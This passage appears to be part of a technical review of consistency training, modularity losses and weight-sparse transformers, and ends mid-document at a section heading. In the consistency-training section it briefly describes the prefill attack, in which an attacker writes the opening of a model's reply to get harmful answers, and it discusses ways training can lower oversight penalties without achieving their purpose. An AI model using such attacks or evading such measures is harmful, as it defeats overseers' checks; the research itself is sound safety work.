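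ACT has no accuracy term, so it relies on a frozen reference to discourage collapse: the activations that the original weights produced on clean prompts. For example, if an activation was originally 0 for one question and 10 for another, a collapsed model that produces 5 for both has a squared error of 25 on each.

The protection is weaker if the reference moves, as it does in methods that compare the model with a slowly updated average of its own past weights. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that if the model settles into a collapsed state, the average converges to the same state and can't pull the model out. A moving reference can still work when the encoder is linear. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cites proofs that a separate target network prevents collapse in that case, but they don't cover deep networks.

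### Shrinking the activations

Suppose two inputs produce the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the next layer applies weights (1, 1) to both. The output is 3 each time, but it comes from a different neuron. The penalty, which is the squared distance between the activations, is 3² + 3² = 18. Dividing the activations by 10 gives (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), and multiplying the weights by 10 gives (10, 10). Both outputs are still 3, and each still comes from its own neuron, but the penalty has fallen by 99%, to 0.18.

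The distance fell from 4.24 to 0.424, but K, the length of the reading weights, rose from 1.41 to 14.1. The bound is their product, which is 6 in both cases, so the guarantee about the outputs is no better. This is a simple case of the change of coordinates that Braun and colleagues used to draw an elephant. Measures of modularity can also depend on the choice of coordinates.

A frozen reference blocks most of the gain. If the wrapped activations have to match the original (3, 0), shrinking them to (0, 0.3) leaves a squared distance of 9.09, and no amount of shrinking gets it below 9. Another remedy is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

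cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. The similarity of (3, 0) and (0, 3) is 0, and it's still 0 after both shrink.

ACT's loss includes the new model's activations on wrapped prompts but not on clean ones, so nothing in it stops the activations on clean prompts from drifting. Training on some clean prompts with the same reference would fix this.

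### A small difference that later layers amplify

Cosine distance has its own weakness, because a large shared component can mask a small difference. The activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. If the next layer has weights (0, 100), it drops the shared component and multiplies the other by 100, giving +10 and −10. These outputs differ by 20, the most the bound allows when the Euclidean distance is 0.2 and K is 100.

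Activations in real models are large enough to make this escape easy. Africa and Mani report that they can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more. If the activations for two inputs share a component of 200, another component could be +5 for one and −5 for the other, and their cosine similarity would still be 0.9988.

A frozen reference doesn't help, since the activations already nearly match it. Comparing outputs as well would catch this example, but it would miss a small signal that affects only outputs that aren't compared, such as what the model writes several turns later.

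An intervention test is more reliable. If a researcher copies the second number from one input's activations into the other's, the output flips from +10 to −10, whereas copying the first number leaves the output unchanged. The test ranks differences by their effect on the output rather than by their size. The researcher still has to look at the right outputs, and a large network has too many directions to try one by one.

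A developer could also limit K during training, which would restrict both this escape and the shrinking one. In a smaller test, Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on clean images but had bounds on K of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they altered images to fool it. For their larger transformer, though, a low bound reduced accuracy by almost half.

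### Agreeing only on the training cases

A penalty doesn't measure how a model handles inputs outside the set it is averaged over. Suppose developers train on twenty ways of stating an opinion, and users also use five others. A model could learn to ignore opinions stated in the twenty ways and still follow those stated in the other five. Its training penalty would be zero, but if all twenty-five wordings were equally common, opinions would still influence it in a fifth of the conversations that contain one.

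The same gap can arise within a single prompt. ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, so text that an attacker adds after the request leaves it fewer positions to compare. Gautam and colleagues describe an extreme case, the prefill attack, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", to get it to answer a harmful request. Tokens in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the attacker's words, which come after it. Any penalty on those activations is therefore zero before training starts, even though the attack is just as effective.

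The natural check for a narrow fix is to train on some cues and test on kinds that the training never used. Gautam and colleagues did this with a model that took on the identity of a historical or fictional figure after reading facts about that figure's life. After BCT with facts about one figure, the model no longer took on the identity of any of the 44 figures tested, 43 of which were not used in that training. This is good evidence against a narrow fix for this kind of cue, but it doesn't cover kinds of cue that nobody thought to test.

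### Goodhart's law

All four escapes lower the measure without achieving its purpose. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about this. Its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is too sweeping, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out when it holds. They write

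M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For a uniformity penalty, G would be the degree to which two inputs share a mechanism, and M would be a score that rises as the penalty falls. In the shrinking example, the whole improvement in M came from ξ. They then ask what happens to G among cases with ever higher M, and distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | The goal as the measure rises |
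|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the measure stays correlated with it |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum |

The outcome depends on how often the discrepancy ξ is extreme. If G and ξ both follow bell curves, are independent and have variances of 4 and 1, then among cases with M above a high threshold m, the average G is about 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of m. Raising M still raises G, so the effect is benign. In another of their examples, ξ is often extreme and tends to be largest when G is small. With one choice of parameters, G averages 1 overall but only about 1/m² among cases with M above m, which is 0.01 for m = 10. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already found a strong effect without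 any link between G and ξ, provided that extreme discrepancies are common enough.

Shrinking the weights looks like a source of extreme discrepancies, because making them ten times smaller cuts the squared distance a hundredfold. But these theorems are about picking the highest scorers from a fixed population, while training changes one network step by step, so we can't use them to determine which outcome a uniformity penalty will have.

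Ordinary weight updates could produce any of the four escapes from the penalty, even in a model that has no information about it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The measure may be an imperfect guide from the start (regressional), or it may track the goal only within the usual range (extremal). It may be correlated with the goal although changing the measure doesn't change the goal (causal), or someone may exploit it on purpose (adversarial). Shrinking the activations is a causal case because it doesn't make the mechanisms more alike, even if similar activations usually accompany shared mechanisms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the adversarial kind for models that actively manipulate the measure, and none of the four escapes requires that.

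### Which solution training reaches

The existence of a way around the uniformity penalty is not evidence that training will lead to it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts from particular weights and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the loss fastest, so it can reach one good solution without ever coming near another.

Whether the penalty brings activations together or only shrinks them depends on which weights training can adjust. If training can move the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) separately, the steepest way to reduce the distance between them is to move them straight toward each other. They meet at (1.5, 1.5), and the output is still 3 with the same reading weights. The network then handles both inputs the same way, as the penalty intends, at least from this layer on. If the only adjustable weight multiplies both activations by the same number s, the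 squared distance is 18s², and training can lower it only by shrinking s. A real network has weights of both kinds, so a training step will usually move the activations closer together and also shrink them.

Developers can make it harder for a model to offset smaller activations with larger reading weights. Many already use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and enlarging the reading weights from (1, 1) to (10, 10) raises that sum from 2 to 200. Gautam and colleagues froze the MLP blocks' weights when they trained on activations, so those blocks couldn't compensate for smaller inputs by enlarging their reading weights.

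Two penalties with the same minimum can also produce different results in training. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to match its MLP activations on clean and wrapped prompts. The rate of biased answers fell from 53% to 7% with cosine distance, but only to 36% when they scaled the activations to a standard length and used squared differences. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both penalties have the same minimum. Gautam and colleagues attribute the gap to lost information about magnitude, but cosine distance ignores overall magnitude too. It seems more likely that averaging tiny differences over thousands of neurons weakened the training signal.

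Conflicting demands may push training toward collapse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a simple model in which samples and their class labels are points, and training pulls each sample and its label together. Collapse, where every point ends up in the same place, gives zero loss but doesn't usually happen. Suppose a sample at 0 belongs with a label at 2, and a sample at 10 belongs with a label at 8. The first pair meets at 1 and the second at 9, so the loss is zero and the classes stay apart.

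If we add an ambiguous sample at 5 that training pulls toward both labels, it pulls the other four points toward itself, and all five end up at 5. Yao and colleagues prove that in their model any fraction of ambiguous samples eventually causes this collapse, at a speed proportional to that fraction. With 5% ambiguous samples, collapse is about twenty times slower than the initial learning. They saw a similar pattern in real networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

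To prevent collapse on the digits, they changed the loss so that one side of each comparison passed through an extra layer, and they added a stop-gradient, which treats the other side as fixed during an update. The extra layer alone did not prevent collapse. The stop-gradient changes how the model is updated, not the loss itself. Collapse remained a solution with zero loss, but training no longer drifted toward it during the 200 passes through the data that they tested. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) had removed only the stop-gradient on a larger image task. The loss quickly reached its minimum, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of chance.

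In consistency training, the closest equivalent of an ambiguous sample is a pair of prompts that shouldn't get the same answer, such as two logical expressions whose different parentheses give different results. The accuracy term pushes their outputs apart while the penalty pushes them together, and the model can satisfy both only by making the difference harder for the penalty to measure. If Yao and colleagues' result carries over, even a small share of such pairs could matter in a long training run, so removing them before training may help as much as using a better distance measure.

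## Experiments with modularity losses

A modularity loss discourages connections between groups of neurons, without comparing inputs. If it moves most of the computation inside the groups, a researcher can study each group alone. Two neighbouring layers of 64 neurons have 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between them. If both layers split into four isolated groups of 16, only 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 connections remain, and the researcher can examine them 256 at a time.

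This only helps an overseer if groups with separate wiring also do separate, recognisable jobs, and experiments have given mixed answers on that.

### Looking for groups in ordinary networks

Early work measured groups that formed without a modularity loss. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used a standard algorithm to divide networks into 12 groups with as little connection weight between them as possible. They calculated the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group, then added up the 12 shares to score the network. Isolated groups score 0, and 12 equal groups drawn at random would score about 12 × 11/12 = 11. Simple networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training and usually lower afterwards. To check that a few large weights didn't explain the low scores, they also scored copies of each network with shuffled weights.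 Large image classifiers reliably scored lower than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

Some of this structure seems to depend on the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, a task that let the networks process each half separately. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks trained on two digits of the same class. But an earlier paper from the same group, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found significant clusterability in networks that had memorised 3,000 random images. Networks trained on pictures of clothing had a similar level, so clusterability isn't evidence that a network has learned anything general.

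Filan and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushed a network to divide into separate parts. The penalty took a lot of computation, so they tested it on a small network that read digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Clusterability rose and accuracy fell only a little.

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections more than short ones. It also periodically swaps neurons within a layer if that lowers the total penalty. Groups form among neighbouring neurons, so nobody has to choose them. A follow-up, *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), reports that the method made automated circuit discovery faster and improved the circuits it found.

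### Clusterability as a training target

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a penalty that is much cheaper to compute. They defined the clusterability of a weight matrix as

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

With k equal groups, chance gives C = 1/k. Ordinary training leaves C close to that level. In an image classifier, the best division into two groups that their algorithm could find scored only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. To raise C, they trained on

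loss = cross-entropy − λC

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. They set λ to 40 for most results and proceeded as follows:

1. Train on cross-entropy alone for a while. This made little difference, so most runs skipped it.
2. Divide the neurons into four equal groups, in the order they happen to be stored.
3. Compute C for each chosen weight matrix and include it in the loss.
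4. Train on the combined loss.

The groups are arbitrary at first, and training rearranges the computation to fit them. Choosing the groups with a clustering algorithm gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, C rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

### A high score despite strong links between groups

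Suppose a neuron has 4 weights of 1 from its own group and 100 weights of 0.1 from other groups. The squared weights add up to 4 inside the group and 100 × 0.01 = 1 outside it, so C = 4/5 = 0.8. But if every input is 1, the neuron's own group contributes 4 and the other groups contribute 10. A researcher who studied the group alone would account for less than a third of the neuron's total input.

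C would be a good guide if the inputs varied independently around zero with equal spread. The small contributions would then mostly cancel, and the other groups would account for exactly 20% of the variance in the neuron's total input. But in many networks activations are never negative, so small contributions can add up. Training can raise C by spreading the outside influence over many small weights, which is a simple case of Goodhart's law.

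The problem shrinks slowly as C rises. At C = 0.99, the 100 outside weights could still be 0.02 each and contribute 2 in total, half as much as the neuron's own group. The experiments used four equal groups, so there are only three outside weights for every inside one. If the inside weights are all equal to each other, and the outside weights are too, the outside contribution at C = 0.99 is about 17% of the inside one.

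*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, used plain weights instead of squares. In the example, that score would be 4/14, or 0.29, which is a much better warning. The 2025 paper switched to squares because positive and negative weights can cancel in a plain sum and squares penalize large weights more. Absolute values would have prevented the cancellation and kept the score at 0.29.

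### Why the conclusion about specialisation changed

Golechha and colleagues used two removal tests to find out what the groups do. In an ON test, they set the activations of all the other groups to zero and check whether the remaining group is sufficient for the task. In an OFF test, they set only one group to zero and check whether the network needs it. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another could recognise ships by itself and helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

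The 2024 workshop paper took results like these as evidence that the penalty produces specialised groups, and the February 2025 version of the later paper also said that groups specialise by task. The abstract of the July 2025 version instead says that clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits".

The conclusion changed mainly because the July version included a control. The 2024 paper had shown ON and OFF results only for the penalised classifier. When Golechha and colleagues ran the same tests on a classifier trained without the penalty, its groups specialised by class too. The original observation was correct, but the penalty hadn't caused it. They also fine-tuned a language model, Gemma-1B, on chemistry questions. It showed hardly any specialisation with or without the penalty, and performed worse with it. They suggest that specialisation depends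 on whether a network's features are concentrated in a few neurons to begin with.

A separate team got a similar result in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026). They trained classifiers on photographs in 100 classes and measured the mutual information between an image's class and which of four groups in the network responds most strongly. Mutual information is 0 if knowing the class doesn't help predict the group, and about 1.39 if the class fully determines the group and all four groups are used equally. It was 0.036 in an ordinary network and 0.049 in one trained with the clusterability penalty, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

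Separate wiring can lead modules to specialise under some conditions. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which sparse connections between two modules produced specialisation. But Béna and Goodman (2025) conclude in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that a fixed notion of specialisation based on wiring is probably too simple.

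### Smaller circuits

The claim about smaller circuits remained after the revision. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection the network could do without and measured the fraction of the network that was left, which they called the effective circuit size. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the penalised one's, with a range of 33% to 90% across classes. On handwritten digits, the average was about 38% more.

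This may only mean that the penalty deleted connections the circuits would otherwise have included. Golechha and colleagues argue against this by counting 1,024 connections between groups, or 0.37% of the network's 271,424 parameters. However, in a 64-by-64 layer with four groups, 1,024 is the number of connections inside groups, and 3,072 run between them. Golechha and colleagues' 2024 chart also shows that the circuits make up no more than about 1% of the network, or some 2,700 parameters, so losing a few hundred connections could explain much of the reduction.

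Smaller circuits are easier for researchers to study, whatever made them smaller. But they don't show that the network handles all trucks the same way, because a circuit found for a whole class can combine several mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues showed with mixed tasks.

### Results on modular addition and GPT-2

Golechha and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It solved the task completely even though every weight matrix split into isolated groups. It represented numbers as combinations of waves, similar to what earlier researchers had found in an ordinary network, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that both networks learned the same algorithm. If so, the penalty changed how the network was organized but not the algorithm it learned. But clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so this similarity isn't enough to tell which algorithm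 a network uses.

The results for GPT-2 Small are harder to interpret because the main text and an appendix describe them differently. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, took examples that the whole model got right, and ran ON tests on each group. According to the main text, one or two groups could usually handle an example alone in the penalised model, while three or four often could in the ordinary one. In the appendix, they describe the same numbers as counts of groups that failed alone. On that reading, three of the four groups could often handle an example alone in the penalised model, while examples in the ordinary model more often needed several groups together.

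On one reading, only one group can handle a given text, so an overseer may be able to explain the answer by studying that group, whereas on the other, three groups can, so the model has backups that could take over when someone removes a faulty one. For 80% of examples in a further test of layer 5, no single group in the penalised model was enough, which fits neither reading well. The GPT-2 experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the penalty does inside a language model.

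### Charging for distance

Modularity losses have produced recognisable modules most clearly in very small networks that control an agent moving on a grid. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) adapted brain-inspired modular training to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and training penalised each connection according to its size and length. As the penalty increased, the networks split into modules that each controlled movement along one axis.

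Soligo and colleagues checked this by changing the weights. When they disabled the forward-and-backward module in one network by setting its parameters to −50, those moves became 83% less frequent. In another network, disabling the up-and-down module reduced those moves by 95%. Reversing the signs of that module's parameters made the agent move wrongly, and its ratio of successful to failed up-and-down moves fell from 37:1 to 1:103. All the networks tested had been trained with the penalty, so an ordinary network might contain similar modules that are harder to find.

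Success rates fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two obstacle-avoidance tasks, and by 0.8% in a task that involved reaching a key. The networks also lost about 90% or more of their parameters, so some of the gain in clarity probably came from their smaller size. In the game Pong, the method produced just one small module, but its wiring showed that the agent relied heavily on the opponent's position. This reliance worked only because the opponent always followed the ball. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the agent with only a minor loss in performance.

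### Charging for activity

C also ignores how active neurons are, so a small weight counts for little even if it carries a large activation. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, derived a penalty that takes this into account. They asked how much extra error random noise in the neurons would cause. In a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra squared error is

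σ² × sum of (outgoing weight)² × |activation|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise and α determines how it grows with activity. With α = 0, the noise is equally strong everywhere, and the expression becomes ordinary weight decay, which produced no modules. With α = 2, it charges for large weights on active neurons.

Qian and colleagues tested the new penalty on networks that received four numbers and had to apply a different function to each. An ordinary network can mix the four inputs early and separate them later, but the networks trained with the penalty kept four separate channels. When the task required combining two inputs at the start, the networks combined them in the first layer and kept the channels separate after that. The effect was much weaker with neurons whose output levels off at high input.

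This penalty works against one way of hiding an influence. A network could compute its first output as

y₁ = f₁(x₁) + g(x₂, x₃, x₄)

where the parts of g cancel and add up to zero on the training data. The output is correct, but irrelevant inputs still affect the intermediate steps, as in a model that raises an option's score and later subtracts the increase. Noise makes the cancellation inexact, and the penalty charges for the extra weights and activity. Given enough data, Qian and colleagues' modular networks made smaller errors under noise than networks trained with weight decay. This is better evidence than a high C that training removed the unwanted influence.

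The amount of data needed is a serious limit. To learn that x₂ doesn't affect y₁, a network needs nearby examples that differ in x₂. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. If one part takes 10 examples, then by the formula four parts would take roughly 40,000 and eight would take roughly 800 million. Qian and colleagues also knew in advance how each task divided into parts, which nobody knows for most of what a language model does.

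### Modules that compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun left the weights unconstrained and instead divided a layer into modules, usually four, keeping only the most active module on for each image. One term in the loss rewarded making one module clearly more active than the others for each image. Another rewarded using all modules equally, which stopped one module from handling every image. Neither term used the class labels.

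Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network, but mutual information between class and module rose from 0.036 to 0.649. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. When Rossigneux and Haroun left all modules on during training, each module was still recognisably more active for some inputs than others but performed poorly alone, so the modules' activity suggested a separation that the computation didn't have.

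Removal tests give a less impressive picture than mutual information. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, removed one module at a time and measured how many percentage points of accuracy were lost:

| Training method | Hidden layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
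| Clusterability penalty | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, competition produced almost the same difference as ordinary training, even though its mutual information was 18 times higher. The clusterability penalty produced the largest difference there, but most classes belonged to only two or three of its four groups. Competition did best in the third layer, and it spread the classes evenly over the modules in both layers.

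### Modularity depends on the coordinates

All the wiring scores assume that single neurons are the right units. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers through separate neurons. Its weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so with one neuron per group, C = 1. If we rotate the layer's output by 45 degrees, the rows become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Every squared weight is then 0.5, so C falls to 0.5, the level of chance. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network computes exactly what it did before.

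The two versions also have the same sum of squared weights, 2, so weight decay doesn't favour separate channels over mixed ones. The rotation leaves the function unchanged only if no nonlinear step comes between the rotation and its reversal. The rotation is therefore a particular concern in a transformer's residual stream, where layers simply add to a shared vector.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tested how much this matters in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers scored the strength of the double dissociation between these two tasks. In networks with smooth, saturating neurons, the score was 0.00 when they assigned individual neurons to tasks. It rose to 0.37 when they could first rotate the activations and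 to 0.47 when they could also stretch and skew them.

C may therefore be low even when modules already exist, and raising it may only line them up with single neurons. That could still help researchers, since they would no longer have to search for the right rotation. In these experiments, the search relied on examples labelled by task, so it can only find separations that someone thought to look for.

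### Whether modules make a model more uniform

A network can be modular without being uniform, or the reverse. The toy model that looks up small sums and calculates larger ones could keep its table in one group and its column-by-column method in another. Its clusterability would be 1, but it would still add in two ways. Merging the two mechanisms wouldn't improve the score, so the penalty doesn't encourage it.

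Networks don't seem to share parts readily by default either. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (*Are Neural Nets Modular?*, 2020) trained masks that pick out the weights a particular function needs, and found that common networks fail to reuse the same parts where they could.

Competition between modules may even make the processing of similar images more varied. In Rossigneux and Haroun's networks, the four modules handled almost equal shares of the images, so the choice of module carries about 1.38 nats of information. The class accounts for 0.65 nats, leaving 0.73. Images of one class are therefore spread over the equivalent of about two modules (e^0.73 ≈ 2), or about four in a layer with 16 modules. In an ordinary layer, every image passes through the same neurons. Some of this variety may be useful, since a close-up of a dog and a distant one may need different processing. Swap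 tests between modules could show whether they recognise the class by the same steps.

Even so, separate modules could help an overseer see when a model uses different mechanisms. If only one module is active at a time, a monitor can record which one handled each input, and a researcher can deliberately sample inputs that use rarely active modules instead of relying on random tests to find them. This benefit depends on each module containing a single mechanism, which none of these penalties requires. A penalty on the total number of weights or active neurons might do more to encourage a model to use the same mechanism for similar inputs, because two mechanisms for the same job usually take up more of the network than one.

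## Experiments with sparsity penalties

Whether scarcity pushes a network to merge duplicate mechanisms depends on what is scarce: connections or active neurons.

### Sparse weights and sparse activations

A network has sparse weights if most of its weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. It has sparse activations if only a few neurons are active on any given input, though each may have many connections. Researchers can encourage either kind of sparsity with a penalty or impose it as a hard limit.

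Suppose a network adds numbers of any length with a mechanism that has 40 connections and activates 20 neurons. It also has a shortcut for one-digit sums, with 15 connections and 5 active neurons. A limit on connections favours dropping the shortcut and using a single mechanism, because the shortcut's 15 connections count however rarely the network uses them. A limit on activity counts neurons only on the inputs that activate them, so it favours keeping the shortcut, which activates 5 neurons on one-digit sums instead of 20.

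Even a limit on weights encourages uniformity only indirectly, because it doesn't compare how the network handles different inputs. If the shortcut makes answers more accurate, training may keep it and cut connections elsewhere. Two simple mechanisms for special cases can also need fewer connections than one general mechanism.

A toy experiment shows how a sparsity penalty can encourage a model to process similar inputs differently. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add two-digit numbers. An ordinary transformer spread information about each digit over all the token positions. One trained with a penalty on attention links between tokens first attended to the digits it had to add, then to the carry only if there was one. The penalized model was much easier to understand, but it processed sums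 with a carry differently from sums without one. The penalty encourages this because skipping an unnecessary step uses fewer links.

### Training with almost no connections

The most detailed experiment with sparse weights comes from OpenAI. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code as follows:

1. Update all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
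2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest entries, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer and fewer entries, until the matrix reaches its target sparsity about halfway through training.
4. Continue training at that level.

A weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that was kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Gao and colleagues also limited activations mildly, keeping about one in four.

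They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They treated the network as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns which nodes to keep and freezes every other node at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). It balances the circuit's size against its errors, allowing a loss of up to 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%, since e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86.

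Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, because they worked with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, because performance dropped severely when Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes.

They measured size by counting edges, so part of the reduction follows directly from the limit on weights. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only ten. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) describes a replication that counted nodes instead. Drori trained models on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same loss. On the third, only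 two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

### Two circuits that researchers could read

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. The first is positive for both single and double marks, so it shows where the string began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model writes.

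The circuit for closing a list selects between "]" for a flat list and "]]" for a list inside another list. Each opening bracket activates a detector, and an attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far. The model uses this average to measure how deeply the lists are nested. A second attention head favours "]]" if the average is above a threshold.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the list's length. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

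Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the full model. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they may use a similar method.

The clearest gain for oversight in the sparsity experiments was that understanding the model's mechanism on short inputs was enough to predict an error on long ones. This worked because the model handled both in the same way, unlike the toy model that adds in two ways.

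Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed unnecessary nodes by hand. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was less tidy than the other two. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value, and a second head later uses the name to find that value.

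### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply full blocks of numbers, and they can't easily skip zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same work, calls this a "terrible cost" that the researchers accept because sparsity makes the circuits clean. Sparse weights prevent interference, in which weak connections join unrelated parts of a network.

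Sparsity also makes models less capable. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. They could improve both circuit size and prediction by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. A wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for them. But they struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million weights in GPT-2 Small.

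Not every node has a single meaning. In the string circuit, some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also responded to things outside the task. In more complex tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes, such as the one that measures list depth, also carry information in how strongly they are active, so an explanation has to cover both when a node is active and how strongly.

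### Circuits that pruning can create

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the mechanism the model uses. Drori showed this with a nonsense task in which the model had to complete a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, instead of "he" or "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version needed about 10. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the model had no reason to learn that task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

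Drori also tested whether the circuits predict what the full model does on new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", which refers to Leo. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can get this right by matching the gender of the person named first or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The two methods give different answers when both people have the same gender.

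The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the two people had opposite genders and 0.81 when they had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times on opposite-gender sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. An overseer who trusted one of those circuits would wrongly predict that the model fails on same-gender sentences.

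One cause is a normalisation step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose a node contributes 1 to a stream of length 10, so its contribution is 0.1 after rescaling. If pruning removes most other contributions and the length falls to 2, the same node contributes 0.5. A few nodes can then produce an effect that required many in the full model. When Drori kept the original scaling, circuits became much larger. Their predictions for same-gender sentences improved in one model but got worse in a smaller one, so the rescaling can't be the only cause.

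These results are a stronger objection to the search than to training with sparse weights. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation but acknowledge that it is a weaker test than giving removed nodes varied, realistic values. Their prediction about long lists is better evidence than circuit size because they checked it on the full model.

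### Whether sparse models reuse mechanisms

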